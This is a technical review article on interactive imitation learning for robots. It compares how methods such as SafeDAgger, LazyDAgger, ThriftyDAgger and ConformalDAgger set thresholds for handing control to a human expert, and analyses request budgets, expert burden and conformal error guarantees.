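# Setting takeover thresholds to a target intervention budget and limiting control switching

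## How a robot decides to hand over control, and what a handoff costs

Imitation learning trains a robot to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. The expert is usually a person steering the robot by remote control, but in simulated experiments it is often a program. The training produces a policy, a function that takes in what the robot senses and returns its next action. In interactive imitation learning, training continues while the robot works. The expert occasionally takes control to show what the robot should have done, and these corrections join the training data. Many systems compute a warning score at every step and hand control to the expert when the score crosses a threshold, so the expert does not have to notice when to step in. The threshold determines how often the expert has to drop other work and how many of the robot's failures the expert catches in time.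 The rule for handing control back affects how long each interruption lasts.

### Why demonstrations alone are not enough

The simplest approach, behaviour cloning, only fits the policy to the demonstrations. But a robot's actions determine what it sees next. A controller that takes one bend slightly too wide reaches a part of the track where the expert never drove. It has no example to copy there, so its next action is likely to be worse.

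*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much a policy's mistakes can compound. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step in the states that the expert visits, its expected cost over a task of T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1 if they stayed isolated, but the bound allows 100 because a single mistake can spoil every step after it. Some problems do reach this worst case.

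More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and his co-authors trained a controller for the racing game Super Tux Kart on a human player's laps, and extra laps did not make the kart fall off the track less often. The laps were all much alike and included no examples of recovering from the controller's mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learned controller sometimes got stuck right up against one, because no demonstration started from that position.

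Their remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations and runs it. The expert then gives the correct action for each state the policy reached, the algorithm retrains on these examples and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In the kart game, with about 1,000 new examples per round, the policy never fell off the track after 15 rounds. In theory, if the expert could recover from any one wrong action at a modest cost, the extra cost grows in proportion to T rather than to its square. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) caution in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that these bounds depend on assumptions about the learning algorithm and on how small an error the policy can achieve in the states it visits, and that they do not guarantee performance on a finite dataset.

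DAgger takes a lot of work when the expert is a person, because every state the robot visits needs a label. The labels may also be poor. The person supplies actions while the robot's policy is mostly in control, and Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that the apparent lag between command and response is likely to degrade those actions and that the arrangement can reduce safety. Letting the expert take control for a stretch avoids much of this, but then something has to determine when each stretch begins and ends.

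### The gate and its two errors

The gate is the rule that determines at each step whether the robot or the expert is in control. In human-gated systems such as HG-DAgger, the expert watches the robot and steps in at will. That works with one robot and an attentive expert. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that continuous watching is a heavy burden, and impractical when a few people supervise many robots. The expert must also guess when the robot is ready to resume control. A robot-gated system triggers the takeover itself, so the expert can do something else in the meantime. Each such handover from robot to expert is called a request.

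Robot-gated systems differ mainly in the warning score they use. Some predict how far the robot's action would depart from the expert's. Others train several policies on overlapping samples of the data and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the state is unfamiliar. Still others estimate the probability that the robot will complete the task. More recently, *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate task progress from video, and the robot hands over control when that estimate drops sharply or stops rising.

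Whatever the score, the gate can make two kinds of error. It can miss a failure by not requesting the expert in a state that needed one, or make a needless request in a state the robot would have handled. For a given score, lowering the threshold catches more failures but also causes more needless requests, so only a better score reduces both errors.

Needless requests are hard to count because once the expert takes over, nobody can see what the robot would have done. Li and his co-authors avoid this problem by recording the robot's unassisted attempts to the end and then checking where the gate would have fired. They score a gate by averaging the share of failed attempts on which it fires and the share of successful attempts on which it does not. This score counts whole attempts, while the definitions above concern single states, so a gate that fires long after the damage is done still counts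 as correct. They therefore also measure how early in a failed attempt the gate fires.

Missed failures do occur on physical robots. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) had a robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with a person available to help. Eight of ten trials failed under LazyDAgger's predecessor, the gate described below. In three of those eight, the system did not request help even though the robot's action was far from the one the person would have chosen.

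### SafeDAgger's threshold

That older gate is SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built for a simulated racing car. The policy takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle between −1 and 1 and a signal for whether to brake. The expert is a program that knows the exact positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. The gate is based on the action discrepancy, the distance between the action the robot proposes and the action the expert takes in the same state. Zhang and Cho measured this as the squared difference in steering angle and ignored the brake.

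Measuring the discrepancy directly would require consulting the expert at every step, which the system is meant to avoid. SafeDAgger therefore trains a second, smaller network to predict whether the discrepancy will exceed a limit τ. If the network predicts "safe", the robot drives for that step; otherwise, the expert drives. Only the states that the network classes as unsafe enter the training data. Both networks need retraining after each round because a better policy has different weaknesses.

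Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering gap of 0.05, or one fortieth of the full range. They chose a value near the 80% quantile of the policy's errors on the initial training examples, so that roughly 20% of the examples counted as unsafe (the exact share of safe examples was 77.7%). Hoque and his co-authors used the same 20% rule when they ran SafeDAgger for comparison.

The 20% in the rule describes the initial dataset, so the expert's share of the driving can differ once the gate operates on the states the car reaches later. On the test tracks, with the policy that had only the initial training, the expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic, which was enough for the car to complete its laps. The share then fell over further rounds of training as the policy improved, even though τ was unchanged. Zhang and Cho give no argument for choosing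 20% over 10% or 30%.

A person also needs some notice before taking the wheel. Zhang and Cho ran one additional experiment in which the second network predicted the discrepancy one second (30 simulator steps) ahead, and they report a similar trend.

The network may mispredict the discrepancy, and even a correct prediction may be a poor guide to danger. ThriftyDAgger emphasizes the second problem. A large gap between the robot's action and the expert's may not matter while a gripper moves through empty space, but a much smaller one can ruin the attempt when the gripper is closing on an object. A single limit on discrepancy will therefore tend to produce needless requests in empty space and missed failures during grasping.

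### Rapid switching around a single threshold

SafeDAgger uses the same test to hand control to the expert and to return it to the robot. The network's output can be read as a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the discrepancy is to exceed τ. The expert has control when the score is 0.5 or above, and the robot has control when it is below 0.5. Suppose the car approaches a mildly difficult bend and the score runs 0.47, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.48 over five steps. The situation has barely changed, and small differences between camera frames could cause this much variation. Yet control has switched four times, and the expert has intervened twice, for one action each time.

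Control can switch too often even without noise, because the expert's corrections tend to lower the score and the robot regains control as soon as the score falls just below the threshold. The robot is then still close to the difficulty that caused the request, and its next few actions may well push the score back over. In the LazyDAgger paper, Hoque and his co-authors describe very short interventions like this, which occur when the network predicts too early that the robot can match the expert. To prevent this, they used hysteresis, setting a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it.

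The ThriftyDAgger paper compares SafeDAgger, which uses an automatic gate to request help, with HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when to intervene. A simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. During training, SafeDAgger made 3.89 requests per successful episode, and the expert performed 19.8 actions, about five per request. Under HG-DAgger, the expert performed 20.3 actions in 1.49 interventions. The automatic gate therefore split a similar amount of work into more than twice as many interventions. The comparison is rough, since each method trains its own policy, which visits different states, and the counts varied a good deal between episodes. The SafeDAgger policy also performed worse without help after training, succeeding in 24 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for the HG-DAgger policy.

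Rapid switching may also harm the robot's learning. *TubeDAgger* (2025) lists unstable behaviour, a poorer training signal and greater dependence on the expert among the effects of rapid switching.

### What a handoff costs

Zhang and Cho measured the burden on the expert by the number of queries, so a hundred one-step takeovers count the same as a single takeover of a hundred steps. This is reasonable when the expert is a program. But a person has to stop other work, gain control of the robot and understand the situation each time before doing anything useful, and may have to walk across the room first.

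The LazyDAgger paper puts this into a formula for expert burden, the time lost to control switches plus the time spent acting:

B = L·C + D

Here C is the expected number of control switches in an episode, counting both directions, and D is the expected number of actions the expert performs. L is the switch latency, the time lost in one switch. One unit of time is how long the expert takes to perform one action. A completed intervention has two switches, one at the start and one at the end.

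The paper's example compares two ways of delivering 20 corrective actions. If the expert takes control ten times for two actions each, there are 20 switches and the burden is 20L + 20. If she takes control twice for ten actions each, there are four switches and the burden is 4L + 20. The two burdens are equal when L = 0, but they are 40 and 24 units when L = 1, and 220 and 60 when L = 10. The gap is always 16L, so the two longer interventions could include up to 16L more actions in total before their burden exceeded that of the ten shorter ones.

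The ThriftyDAgger paper, by a largely overlapping group, writes the burden differently:

B = C·(L + I)

C now counts only the switches from robot to expert (the requests). L is the sum of the latencies in both directions, and I is the expected number of expert actions per intervention.

| | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| What C counts | Switches in either direction | Requests only |
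| What L covers | One switch | Both switches of an intervention |
| Expert's actions | D, total per episode | I, per intervention |
| Ten takeovers of two actions | 20L + 20 | 10L + 20 |
| Two takeovers of ten actions | 4L + 20 | 2L + 20 |

The two formulas agree once the units match. If switching to expert control takes as long as switching back, an L of 5 in the LazyDAgger formula describes the same delay as an L of 10 in the ThriftyDAgger formula. Using a latency value from one paper in the other's formula without converting it will misstate the time lost to switching by a factor of two.

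Both versions count the expert's time but not the time a robot spends waiting for help. The LazyDAgger paper also assumes that the task can pause during the handover, which suits fabric folding much better than driving in traffic.

Both papers aim to train a policy that matches the expert as closely as possible while keeping the burden B under a limit the expert finds acceptable. A gate controls B only indirectly, through a threshold, and SafeDAgger's 20% rule gives little indication of what burden that threshold will produce. In an episode of 500 steps, an expert who acts on 10% of them may have received one request or fifty. By the LazyDAgger formula, the burden is 2L + 50 for one request and 100L + 50 for fifty. ThriftyDAgger therefore limits the number of requests, on the grounds that this number accounts for most of the burden when switches are slow enough.

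## Choosing a request budget first and deriving the threshold from it

SafeDAgger starts with a limit on action discrepancy, and the number of requests follows from that limit. In ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, the user instead sets a request budget, and the system works out thresholds that should produce about that many requests. The budget is a single number, α, which is the target share of time steps at which the gate may hand control to the expert. An α of 0.01 means roughly one request in every hundred steps.

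The argument for starting with the budget is mostly practical. Someone supervising several robots alongside other work can estimate how many interruptions an hour are tolerable, but would struggle to say whether an estimated failure risk of 0.4 or 0.6 should trigger a handover. The scores come from trained networks, so the same number can mean different things in two tasks, or in one task before and after retraining. Hoque and colleagues point out that the robot's performance and the expert's burden can be sensitive to the thresholds. For their comparisons, they had to tune LazyDAgger's two thresholds by hand, whereas ThriftyDAgger's followed from α = 0.01 in all three tasks they trained it on.

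### Two warning scores

ThriftyDAgger requests intervention when the robot is in an unfamiliar state or seems likely to fail, using a separate score for each condition.

The novelty score measures how unfamiliar a state is. Hoque and colleagues train five neural networks on the expert's data, each on its own random sample of the recorded steps. The networks propose similar actions in states that resemble the demonstrations, but their proposals vary widely in states far from any demonstration, where the data doesn't constrain them. The novelty score is the variance of the proposals, calculated separately for each component of the action (such as sideways movement or rotation) and then averaged. If the five networks propose sideways moves of 0.30, 0.31, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.30, the variance is 0.00004. If they propose 0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and −0.4, it is 0.27.

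Measuring novelty alone misses states that are familiar but difficult. In the ring-threading task, which Hoque and colleagues call peg insertion, the ring sometimes gets wedged against the side of the cylinder. The expert's demonstrations pass close to that position, so the five networks may well agree on an action even though the robot is stuck.

Another network estimates the probability that the robot will reach the goal if it continues with its current policy. The risk score is one minus that estimate. The network learns from steps taken by the robot and the expert. When a step reaches the goal, the training target is 1. Otherwise, the target is the network's own estimate for the next state, multiplied by 0.9999. Over many updates, high values spread backwards from the goal to the states that lead to it. The multiplier slightly discounts distant successes, but a success 100 steps away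 still counts for 0.99, so the estimate stays close to a plain probability.

The estimate can be fairly crude because it is used only to separate the states where the robot needs help from the rest, not to choose the robot's actions. On the project's web page, Hoque and colleagues argue that it therefore needs much less data than similar networks in reinforcement learning. They also show one request of each kind from early in training. In one, the robot misses its grasp and ends up in a state novel enough to trigger a handover. In the other, the risk score triggers the request because the ring starts in an awkward position that the still weak policy is unlikely to manage.

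### From the budget to the thresholds

The system scores all the states the robot has visited under its own control and sets each of the two entry thresholds at the (1 − α) quantile of the corresponding score, so that a share α of those scores lies above it. During an episode, the gate triggers a request as soon as either score exceeds its threshold.

Control returns to the robot only when the risk is below the median risk of the robot-visited states and the action discrepancy is below its mean over the expert-visited states. At this point the system can measure the discrepancy instead of predicting it, by comparing the expert's actual action with the robot's proposed one. Hoque and colleagues use this comparison in place of the novelty score because it shows more precisely whether the robot is in a familiar state. As in LazyDAgger, the condition for returning control to the robot is stricter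 than the condition for handing it to the expert.

Suppose the system has stored 5,000 robot-visited states and α is 0.01. It sorts their risk scores from lowest to highest and sets the risk threshold at the 0.99 quantile, the 4,950th score, which leaves 50 states above it. Say this threshold is 0.62 and the median risk is 0.18. The system sets the novelty threshold the same way, and again 50 states lie above it, though not necessarily the same 50.

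In the next episode the ring starts to jam, and the risk rises from 0.35 to 0.48 to 0.65, at which point the expert takes over. As she frees the ring, the risk drops to 0.50, then 0.30, then 0.16. A gate with a single threshold would have returned control at 0.50. ThriftyDAgger returns control only once the risk is below the median, which happens at 0.16, and the expert's action and the robot's proposal differ by less than the mean discrepancy.

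Only the entry thresholds depend on α. Doubling α to 0.02 would lower them to the 4,900th score in each list.

A quantile threshold selects states by the rank of their risk scores, not their size. If the risk network overstates every risk by the same factor, the threshold rises by that factor too, and the gate selects the same states. One value of α can therefore serve several tasks when a fixed risk threshold could not. However, the threshold does not account for how good the policy is overall. With a 1% budget, the gate selects the top 1% of risk scores whether the policy fails half its attempts or almost none, so if more than 1% of states need the expert, some of them will fall below the threshold.

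ThriftyDAgger recalculates the thresholds after every episode. In the pseudocode, this happens just before the policy is retrained, so each new policy starts with thresholds derived from its predecessor. The pseudocode also derives the first thresholds from the expert's demonstrations, although the rule in the main text refers to states that the robot visited. The five networks were trained on those demonstrations, so they should agree more closely there than elsewhere. Novelty thresholds from that data would probably be too low, and the first episodes would then contain more requests than α specifies.

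### Why the realised rate misses the target

The quantile rule sets each threshold so that a share α of the stored scores lies above it, but the share of future steps that trigger a request can be quite different from α.

Either score can trigger a request. In the example, the gate flags 1% of the stored states if the 50 high-risk states are also the 50 high-novelty states, and 2% if the two groups do not overlap. The combined share therefore lies between α and 2α, and it will be close to 2α when the two scores pick out different states, as intended. A user who wants no more than 1% in total could use the 0.995 quantile for each score.

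Correlation between successive scores, by contrast, lowers the request rate. If the robot has jammed the ring at one step, the ring is usually still jammed at the next, so high scores come in runs. Suppose the 50 high-risk states form five runs of ten. Only the first state in each run triggers a request, because the expert is in control for the rest, so there are five requests rather than 50. Runs also make the number of requests erratic, since one hour may contain several and the next none.

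The stored states also come from earlier in training, so the actual request rate can differ from α. Early on, most of them are near the ring, because the robot rarely picks it up. Once the robot does pick it up, it reaches the cylinder, where it has hardly been before, and the novelty score could exceed its threshold at far more than 1% of the steps. Later, when the policy is competent throughout the task, the rate may fall below α. The expert's help also changes the states, since the robot resumes from wherever she left it. Some stored states come from unassisted test runs, which Hoque and colleagues carried out every 2,000 steps to train the risk network. If the robot gets stuck in one of these runs, it gets no help, and the run continues until it succeeds or reaches the time limit. The run can therefore add many high scores to the store and raise the thresholds.

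For peg insertion with a target of 1%, Hoque and colleagues report that novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, and they describe both as approximately within the budget. That is fair for each score alone, but an expert has to handle both kinds of switch, which total 1.94% of steps, almost twice the target.

The training totals in the paper's appendix give a different rate. The robot controlled 5,847 of the 10,000 training steps and made 84 requests, which is 1.44% of the steps it controlled. Hoque and colleagues report the 1.15% and 0.79% without the counts behind them, so it is unclear why the two calculations disagree. Over all 10,000 steps, the request rate is 0.84%, which is under the target.

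The 1.44% figure is the one to compare with the quantile rule, because the gate can trigger a request only while the robot is in control. The expert may care more about the 0.84% figure, which is closer to the number of interruptions per hour. But that figure is lower partly because the interventions were long, and the robot cannot trigger another request while the expert is steering.

The same calculation is possible for the other two tasks, stacking one block on another in simulation and routing a cable around four pegs with a physical surgical robot. The target was 1% in each. LazyDAgger has no budget setting and serves as a comparison.

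| Training run | Requests | Steps under the robot | Steps under the expert | Requests per robot step | Requests per step overall | Expert's share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger, peg insertion | 84 | 5,847 | 4,153 | 1.44% | 0.84% | 41.5% |
| ThriftyDAgger, block stacking | 153 | 5,804 | 4,196 | 2.64% | 1.53% | 42.0% |
| ThriftyDAgger, cable routing | 27 | 1,153 | 347 | 2.34% | 1.80% | 23.1% |
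| LazyDAgger, peg insertion | 82 | 9,004 | 996 | 0.91% | 0.82% | 10.0% |
| LazyDAgger, block stacking | 85 | 8,737 | 1,263 | 0.97% | 0.85% | 12.6% |

In block stacking and cable routing, ThriftyDAgger's requests exceeded 2% of the robot-controlled steps, which is more than two scores with a 1% target each can explain. The most likely explanation is that the robot kept reaching states that scored higher than the stored ones. LazyDAgger came closer to one request per hundred robot steps in both simulated tasks, although Hoque and colleagues had tuned it to balance burden and performance, not to reach a particular request rate.

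The ThriftyDAgger paper also tested versions of the method that used only one of the scores. In peg insertion, the version with only the risk score made requests at 0.81% of robot-controlled steps, and the version with only the novelty score at 0.96%. Both rates are just under the target, and the full method's 1.44% lies between α and 2α, as the overlap argument predicts. In block stacking, the single-score rates were 0.46% and 1.19%, but the full method reached 2.64%, well above their sum. Each version trained its own policy and so visited different states, which limits what the comparison can prove.

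### Requests and the expert's time

The project page for ThriftyDAgger describes the method as limiting the expert's burden "to desired values", but α does not do this if burden includes the time spent steering. For peg insertion, the appendix lists 6,840 human actions under ThriftyDAgger, of which 2,687 are demonstrations recorded beforehand and 4,153 are corrections during training. LazyDAgger's 3,683 human actions include the same 2,687 demonstration steps, which leaves 996 corrections. The two methods interrupted the expert almost equally often, 84 times under ThriftyDAgger and 82 under LazyDAgger, but she spent more than four times as long in control under ThriftyDAgger because the average intervention lasted 49 steps instead of 12.

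The ThriftyDAgger paper's formula for burden gives 84L + 4,153 for ThriftyDAgger and 82L + 996 for the other method, where L is the total delay of switching control in both directions. ThriftyDAgger's burden is larger at every latency because it has slightly more requests and far more steps, but the additional corrections produced a policy that succeeded more often without help.

The argument for limiting requests assumed that switching is slow, but when interventions last 49 steps, the delay would also have to reach 49 steps to take up half of the person's time. Cable routing comes closer to that point, because interventions there averaged 13 steps. The expert's commands took effect one second apart, so a person who needs more than about 13 seconds to stop other work, reach the controls and later return would spend more time switching than steering.

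The expert's share of the time follows from two quantities. Let r be the number of requests per robot-controlled step and I the average number of expert steps per request. For every step under the robot there are then r·I steps under the expert, so that

expert's share = r·I / (1 + r·I).

For peg insertion, r is 0.0144 and I is 49.4, which gives the 41.5% in the table. If the actual rate had been exactly 1%, interventions would still have taken up 33% of the steps. With LazyDAgger's shorter interventions, a 1% rate would have taken up about 11%.

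The formula can also be solved for r. To keep the expert's share at 10% with interventions of 49 steps, r would have to be about 0.0022, or one request per 445 robot-controlled steps. This assumes that interventions stay the same length when requests become rarer, which is doubtful. With a stricter threshold, the robot requests help only in the worst states, and the expert may need longer to recover from those.

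The length of an intervention depends mainly on the exit rule, which α does not affect. In peg insertion, the version without the risk score averaged 11 expert steps per request, while the version without the novelty score, which kept the risk test, averaged 43. Requiring the risk to fall below the median means the expert must bring the robot to a state safer than half of those it has visited. If a whole phase of the task is riskier than the median, she may have to complete that phase herself. Hoque and colleagues mention that choosing another quantile for the exit threshold would adjust the mean length, so a user who wants to budget the expert's time would have to set that quantile as well as α.

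Li and colleagues budget the expert's time in their experiments with Reward-DAgger. In each of three rounds of simulated training, they collect corrections until they have 3,000 successful expert steps, however many requests that takes. Once the expert takes over, she stays in control until the episode ends, so a needless request uses up part of the budget on an episode that the robot would have completed. On physical robots, they found that ThriftyDAgger often triggered requests during successful attempts, particularly in the early rounds. A gate that flags the top 1% of scores would tend to do this, since even a flawless attempt contains states that score higher than the rest.

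The share of time each robot needs help also determines how many robots one person can supervise. Three robots that each needed the expert for 41.5% of their steps would together need about 1.25 people, even if every request came at a convenient moment. Research on robot fleets therefore tends to fix the number of people rather than the rate of requests. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to allocate several remote operators across many robots. *IIFL* (2023), which builds on that work, states explicitly that there are fewer people than robots and that each person can help only one robot at a time.

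In a fleet, a robot's chance of getting help depends on the other robots' states as well as its own. If operators go to the robots with the highest warning scores, the effective threshold rises when several robots are in trouble at once and falls when few are. Hoque, Chen and colleagues compare allocation rules by the return on human effort, which is the fleet's performance relative to the human work it required. In a simulation with 100 robots, their best algorithm achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives, so which robot gets help can matter a great deal even when the number of operators stays the same.

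### Whether the budget should change as the robot learns

Hoque and colleagues used α = 0.01 throughout and left the effect of other values to future work. They suggest that α could vary over time, such as being lower at night, when fewer operators are available, and higher during training than after deployment, when the policy is usually better.

Very small budgets would make the threshold hard to estimate reliably. With 5,000 stored states and a night-time α of 0.002, only ten scores lie above each threshold. Because high scores come in runs, all ten could come from a single mishap, and the threshold would then reflect that one event. A system with a very small budget needs a much larger store of states or another way to estimate the extreme scores.

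Another objection to a constant α is that a robot needs less help as it improves. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) criticise earlier methods for relying on a preset target intervention rate, which does not adjust as the robot becomes proficient. They reran ThriftyDAgger on a simulated driving task and a grid-world navigation task, with targets of 5% for novelty and 1% for risk and a trained program as the expert. On a simplified road with traffic cones and a roadblock, ThriftyDAgger triggered requests almost continuously along the straight section during the first 2,000 steps. After 4,000 steps it still triggered requests near the obstacles, while their own method, AIM, no longer needed help.

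However, AIM's entry threshold is itself the 0.95 quantile of the scores on states the robot has visited, and the system recalculates it as training proceeds. If all the scores fell together, the threshold would fall with them and the rate would stay near 5%. The rate can decline only if the robot's current states score lower than the stored ones. ThriftyDAgger's rate can decline in the same way, so the difference between the methods probably comes from what their scores measure, not from the quantile rule. AIM's advantage was also uneven. In the main driving benchmark, where training stopped at about 2,000 expert steps, the expert supplied 24% of the steps under AIM and 21% under ThriftyDAgger. In the grid world, the shares were 9% and 27%.

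After training, ThriftyDAgger's request rate fell on one task but not on another. For peg insertion, Hoque and colleagues ran the finished policy for 20 episodes with the gate still active. It made 27 requests in 1,696 robot-controlled steps, a rate of 1.6%, which is no lower than during training. However, the interventions were much shorter, and the expert's share of the steps halved to 20%. On the physical cable task, the rate fell from 2.3% to 0.7%, but that result is based on only six requests.

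*ARMADA* (2025) suggests that the need for help can drop a long way with further training. It describes a system in which several physical robots detect their own failures and share human operators. After two rounds of further training, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system, Sirius. ARMADA started from a higher rate, partly because of the way it rewinds the robot after a failure, so it had more room to improve. A fixed request budget that was right for the first round would have been too generous by the third.

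A system can avoid this by treating the budget as a maximum that it doesn't have to reach. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this approach in a simulated grasping task, where the robot learns from rewards and can consult an oracle. The proposed method used about 13% of its nominal budget, and a version that always consulted the oracle used 27%. Both succeeded in every evaluation, but so did a version that consulted the oracle at random and also used about 13%. The budget never came close to running out, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to use a scarce one.

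*SynAct* (2026) compares different budgets for software agents that run on language models. It ranks an agent's decisions by how informative an expert's feedback on them should be, and shows the expert only the top share. When the expert saw half of the ranked decisions, the agents' accuracy rose by an average of 6.8 percentage points, but in five of six settings it rose less than when the expert saw a quarter. These are averages over three repetitions, and giving feedback to a software agent differs from taking over a moving robot. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a larger α always produces a better policy.

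Some requests may also be wasted because the expert cannot solve the problem either. For agents that operate websites, *When and What to Teach* (2026) uses past attempts to estimate whether the teacher is likely to succeed before using part of the budget. ThriftyDAgger's risk score estimates only whether the robot will fail, and the method assumes that the expert can do better.

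## Choosing a tolerated error rate first and letting the number of requests vary

A request budget limits how often the robot interrupts the expert, but not how often it makes errors. The alternative is to choose a tolerable error rate, derive the threshold from it, and accept however many requests result. This makes most sense where a mistake is worse than an interruption. Someone whose robot handles glassware may know that she can tolerate one failed task in twenty, yet have no view on whether ten requests a day is better than thirty.

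Methods of this kind usually use α for the tolerated rate, which ThriftyDAgger uses for its request budget. They also differ in what they count as an error, so an α of 0.05 in one method can't be compared with an α of 0.05 in another.

### Needless requests in successful runs

A request is needless if the robot would have completed the run alone. A user can therefore set a limit on needless requests using only recordings of successful runs.

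*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets its initial threshold from a tolerated error rate α, which is roughly the share of successful runs in which the gate makes at least one needless request. Its robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The warning score measures how far the network's internal features depart from the patterns in the training demonstrations. The system takes the highest score from each successful calibration run and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of these maxima. It later adjusts the threshold in response to the expert's corrections. The paper gives no value for α and claims no guarantee.

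Conformal calibration, which changes the quantile slightly, does give a guarantee. Suppose there are 99 successful runs and α is 0.05. The system sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of the 99 maxima. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 maxima are ranked. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, so the chance of a needless request is 5%. In general, with N runs, the threshold is the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For an α of 0.05, this requires at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the largest maximum.

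The guarantee depends on the new run resembling the calibration runs. TimelyDAgger calibrates under the policy's training conditions, then operates with objects in new positions or of new kinds. Successful runs there may well score higher, and the rate of needless requests would then exceed α. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures, since a threshold too high to trigger would produce no needless requests but miss every failure.

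The quantile of the maxima is very different from a quantile of individual step scores, which ThriftyDAgger uses. Consider a task of 175 steps and a threshold that 1% of steps exceed. If steps were independent, the chance of at least one request in a run would be 1 − 0.99^175, or about 83%. But steps are not independent, and if high scores always came ten at a time, the same 1% rate would produce requests in only about 16% of episodes. The per-step rate is therefore a poor guide to how many episodes the gate will interrupt. Even if steps were independent, limiting needless requests to 5% of episodes would require a per-step rate of about 0.03%, and estimating such an extreme quantile takes many thousands of steps.

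*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) sets a per-step threshold and measures its effect per episode. The robot uses a diffusion policy, which produces a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. The warning score is the policy's training loss on the actions it has just proposed. The system adds noise to those actions and checks how well the network can remove it. A large error suggests a situation unlike the training data. The threshold is a quantile, usually 0.99, of the same loss over individual training data points. In most tasks, the gate triggers a request only after two consecutive scores above the threshold, which filters out brief spikes.

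Lee and colleagues then trained policies to succeed about half the time, ran each for 100 episodes without help, and recorded whether each gate would have requested the expert. All the gates used the same quantile and the same number of consecutive violations. The table shows the share of successful episodes in which each gate would have made a needless request.

| Simulated task | Quantile | Scores in a row | Diff-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
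|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 0.99 | 2 | 23% | 79% |
| Pushing, one expert | 0.99 | 1 | 8% | 98% |
| Pushing, two experts | 0.90 | 2 | 48% | 34% |
| Plugging in a charger | 0.99 | 2 | 18% | 69% |

Each figure is based on roughly 50 successful episodes, so differences of a few points mean little. But in the pushing task with one expert, the same nominal 1% rate produced needless requests in 8% of successful episodes with one score and in 98% with the other. If steps were independent, two high scores in a row would occur in fewer than 2% of runs, even over 175 steps. Yet the rates of 23% and 18% came from shorter tasks. High scores evidently cluster, and the robot's own actions probably also score higher than the training data used to set the threshold.

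### How often the expert's action falls outside the robot's range

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) limits how often the policy mispredicts the expert, rather than how often the gate makes a needless request. Its method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action the robot proposes and adjusts the interval's width so that the expert's action falls outside it at a share α of steps. If the robot proposes moving 3 cm to the left and the interval extends 1 cm either way, an expert who would move 3.5 cm counts as covered and one who would move 5 cm counts as a miss. The interval is wide when the robot has recently predicted the expert poorly, and a sufficiently wide interval triggers a request.

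Conformal calibration on stored data would not work well here, because the expert's habits and the robot's states both change. ConformalDAgger therefore uses quantile tracking, an existing technique that corrects the interval after every observation. In its simplest form, the half-width q changes according to

q(t+1) = q(t) + γ·(err(t) − α),

where err is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss widens the interval by 0.009 and a hit narrows it by 0.001. The width is stable when there are nine hits for every miss, which is a 10% error rate. ConformalDAgger keeps separate upper and lower widths for each component of the action, so the interval can be lopsided. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes methods of this type as repeated guesses at a threshold,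 with each guess revised in the light of the last result.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, the total change in q equals γ times the difference between the number of misses and αT. When q is above the largest possible discrepancy B, no misses occur and q falls. When q is below zero, every step is a miss and q rises. The total change is therefore at most B + γ in magnitude, so the average error rate is within (B + γ)/(γT) of α. This bound requires no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds even if the expert changes her mind halfway.

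A robot sees the expert's action only at some steps, so ConformalDAgger leaves q unchanged at the other steps. When the robot does see the expert's action, ConformalDAgger divides the step size by p, the probability of seeing the action at that step. If p is 0.2, each observed action counts five times, to make up for the four that the robot probably missed. When γ and p are constant, the limit on the average error becomes (B + γ/p)/(γT).

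This guarantee is weak in a short episode. With discrepancies between 0 and 1, a step size of 0.05 and p = 0.2, the error rate must be within 0.25 percentage points of its target after 10,000 steps, but only within 25 points after 100 steps, so a 10% target allows an error rate of up to 35%. ConformalDAgger also resets the interval at the start of every episode, so the bound does not keep tightening from one episode to the next. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite and rely on their experiments to show that the method is useful. Their proof averages over which steps happen to have an expert action, so the error rate in a single run can be further from its target than the formula suggests.

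The correction for missing labels assumes that, in a given state, whether the robot sees the expert's action is independent of whether the interval would miss it. The experiments satisfy this assumption by having the expert step in at random on 20% of steps. A real supervisor steps in when something looks wrong, so the interval would miss more often on the steps she corrects than on those she lets pass, and it would probably become too wide.

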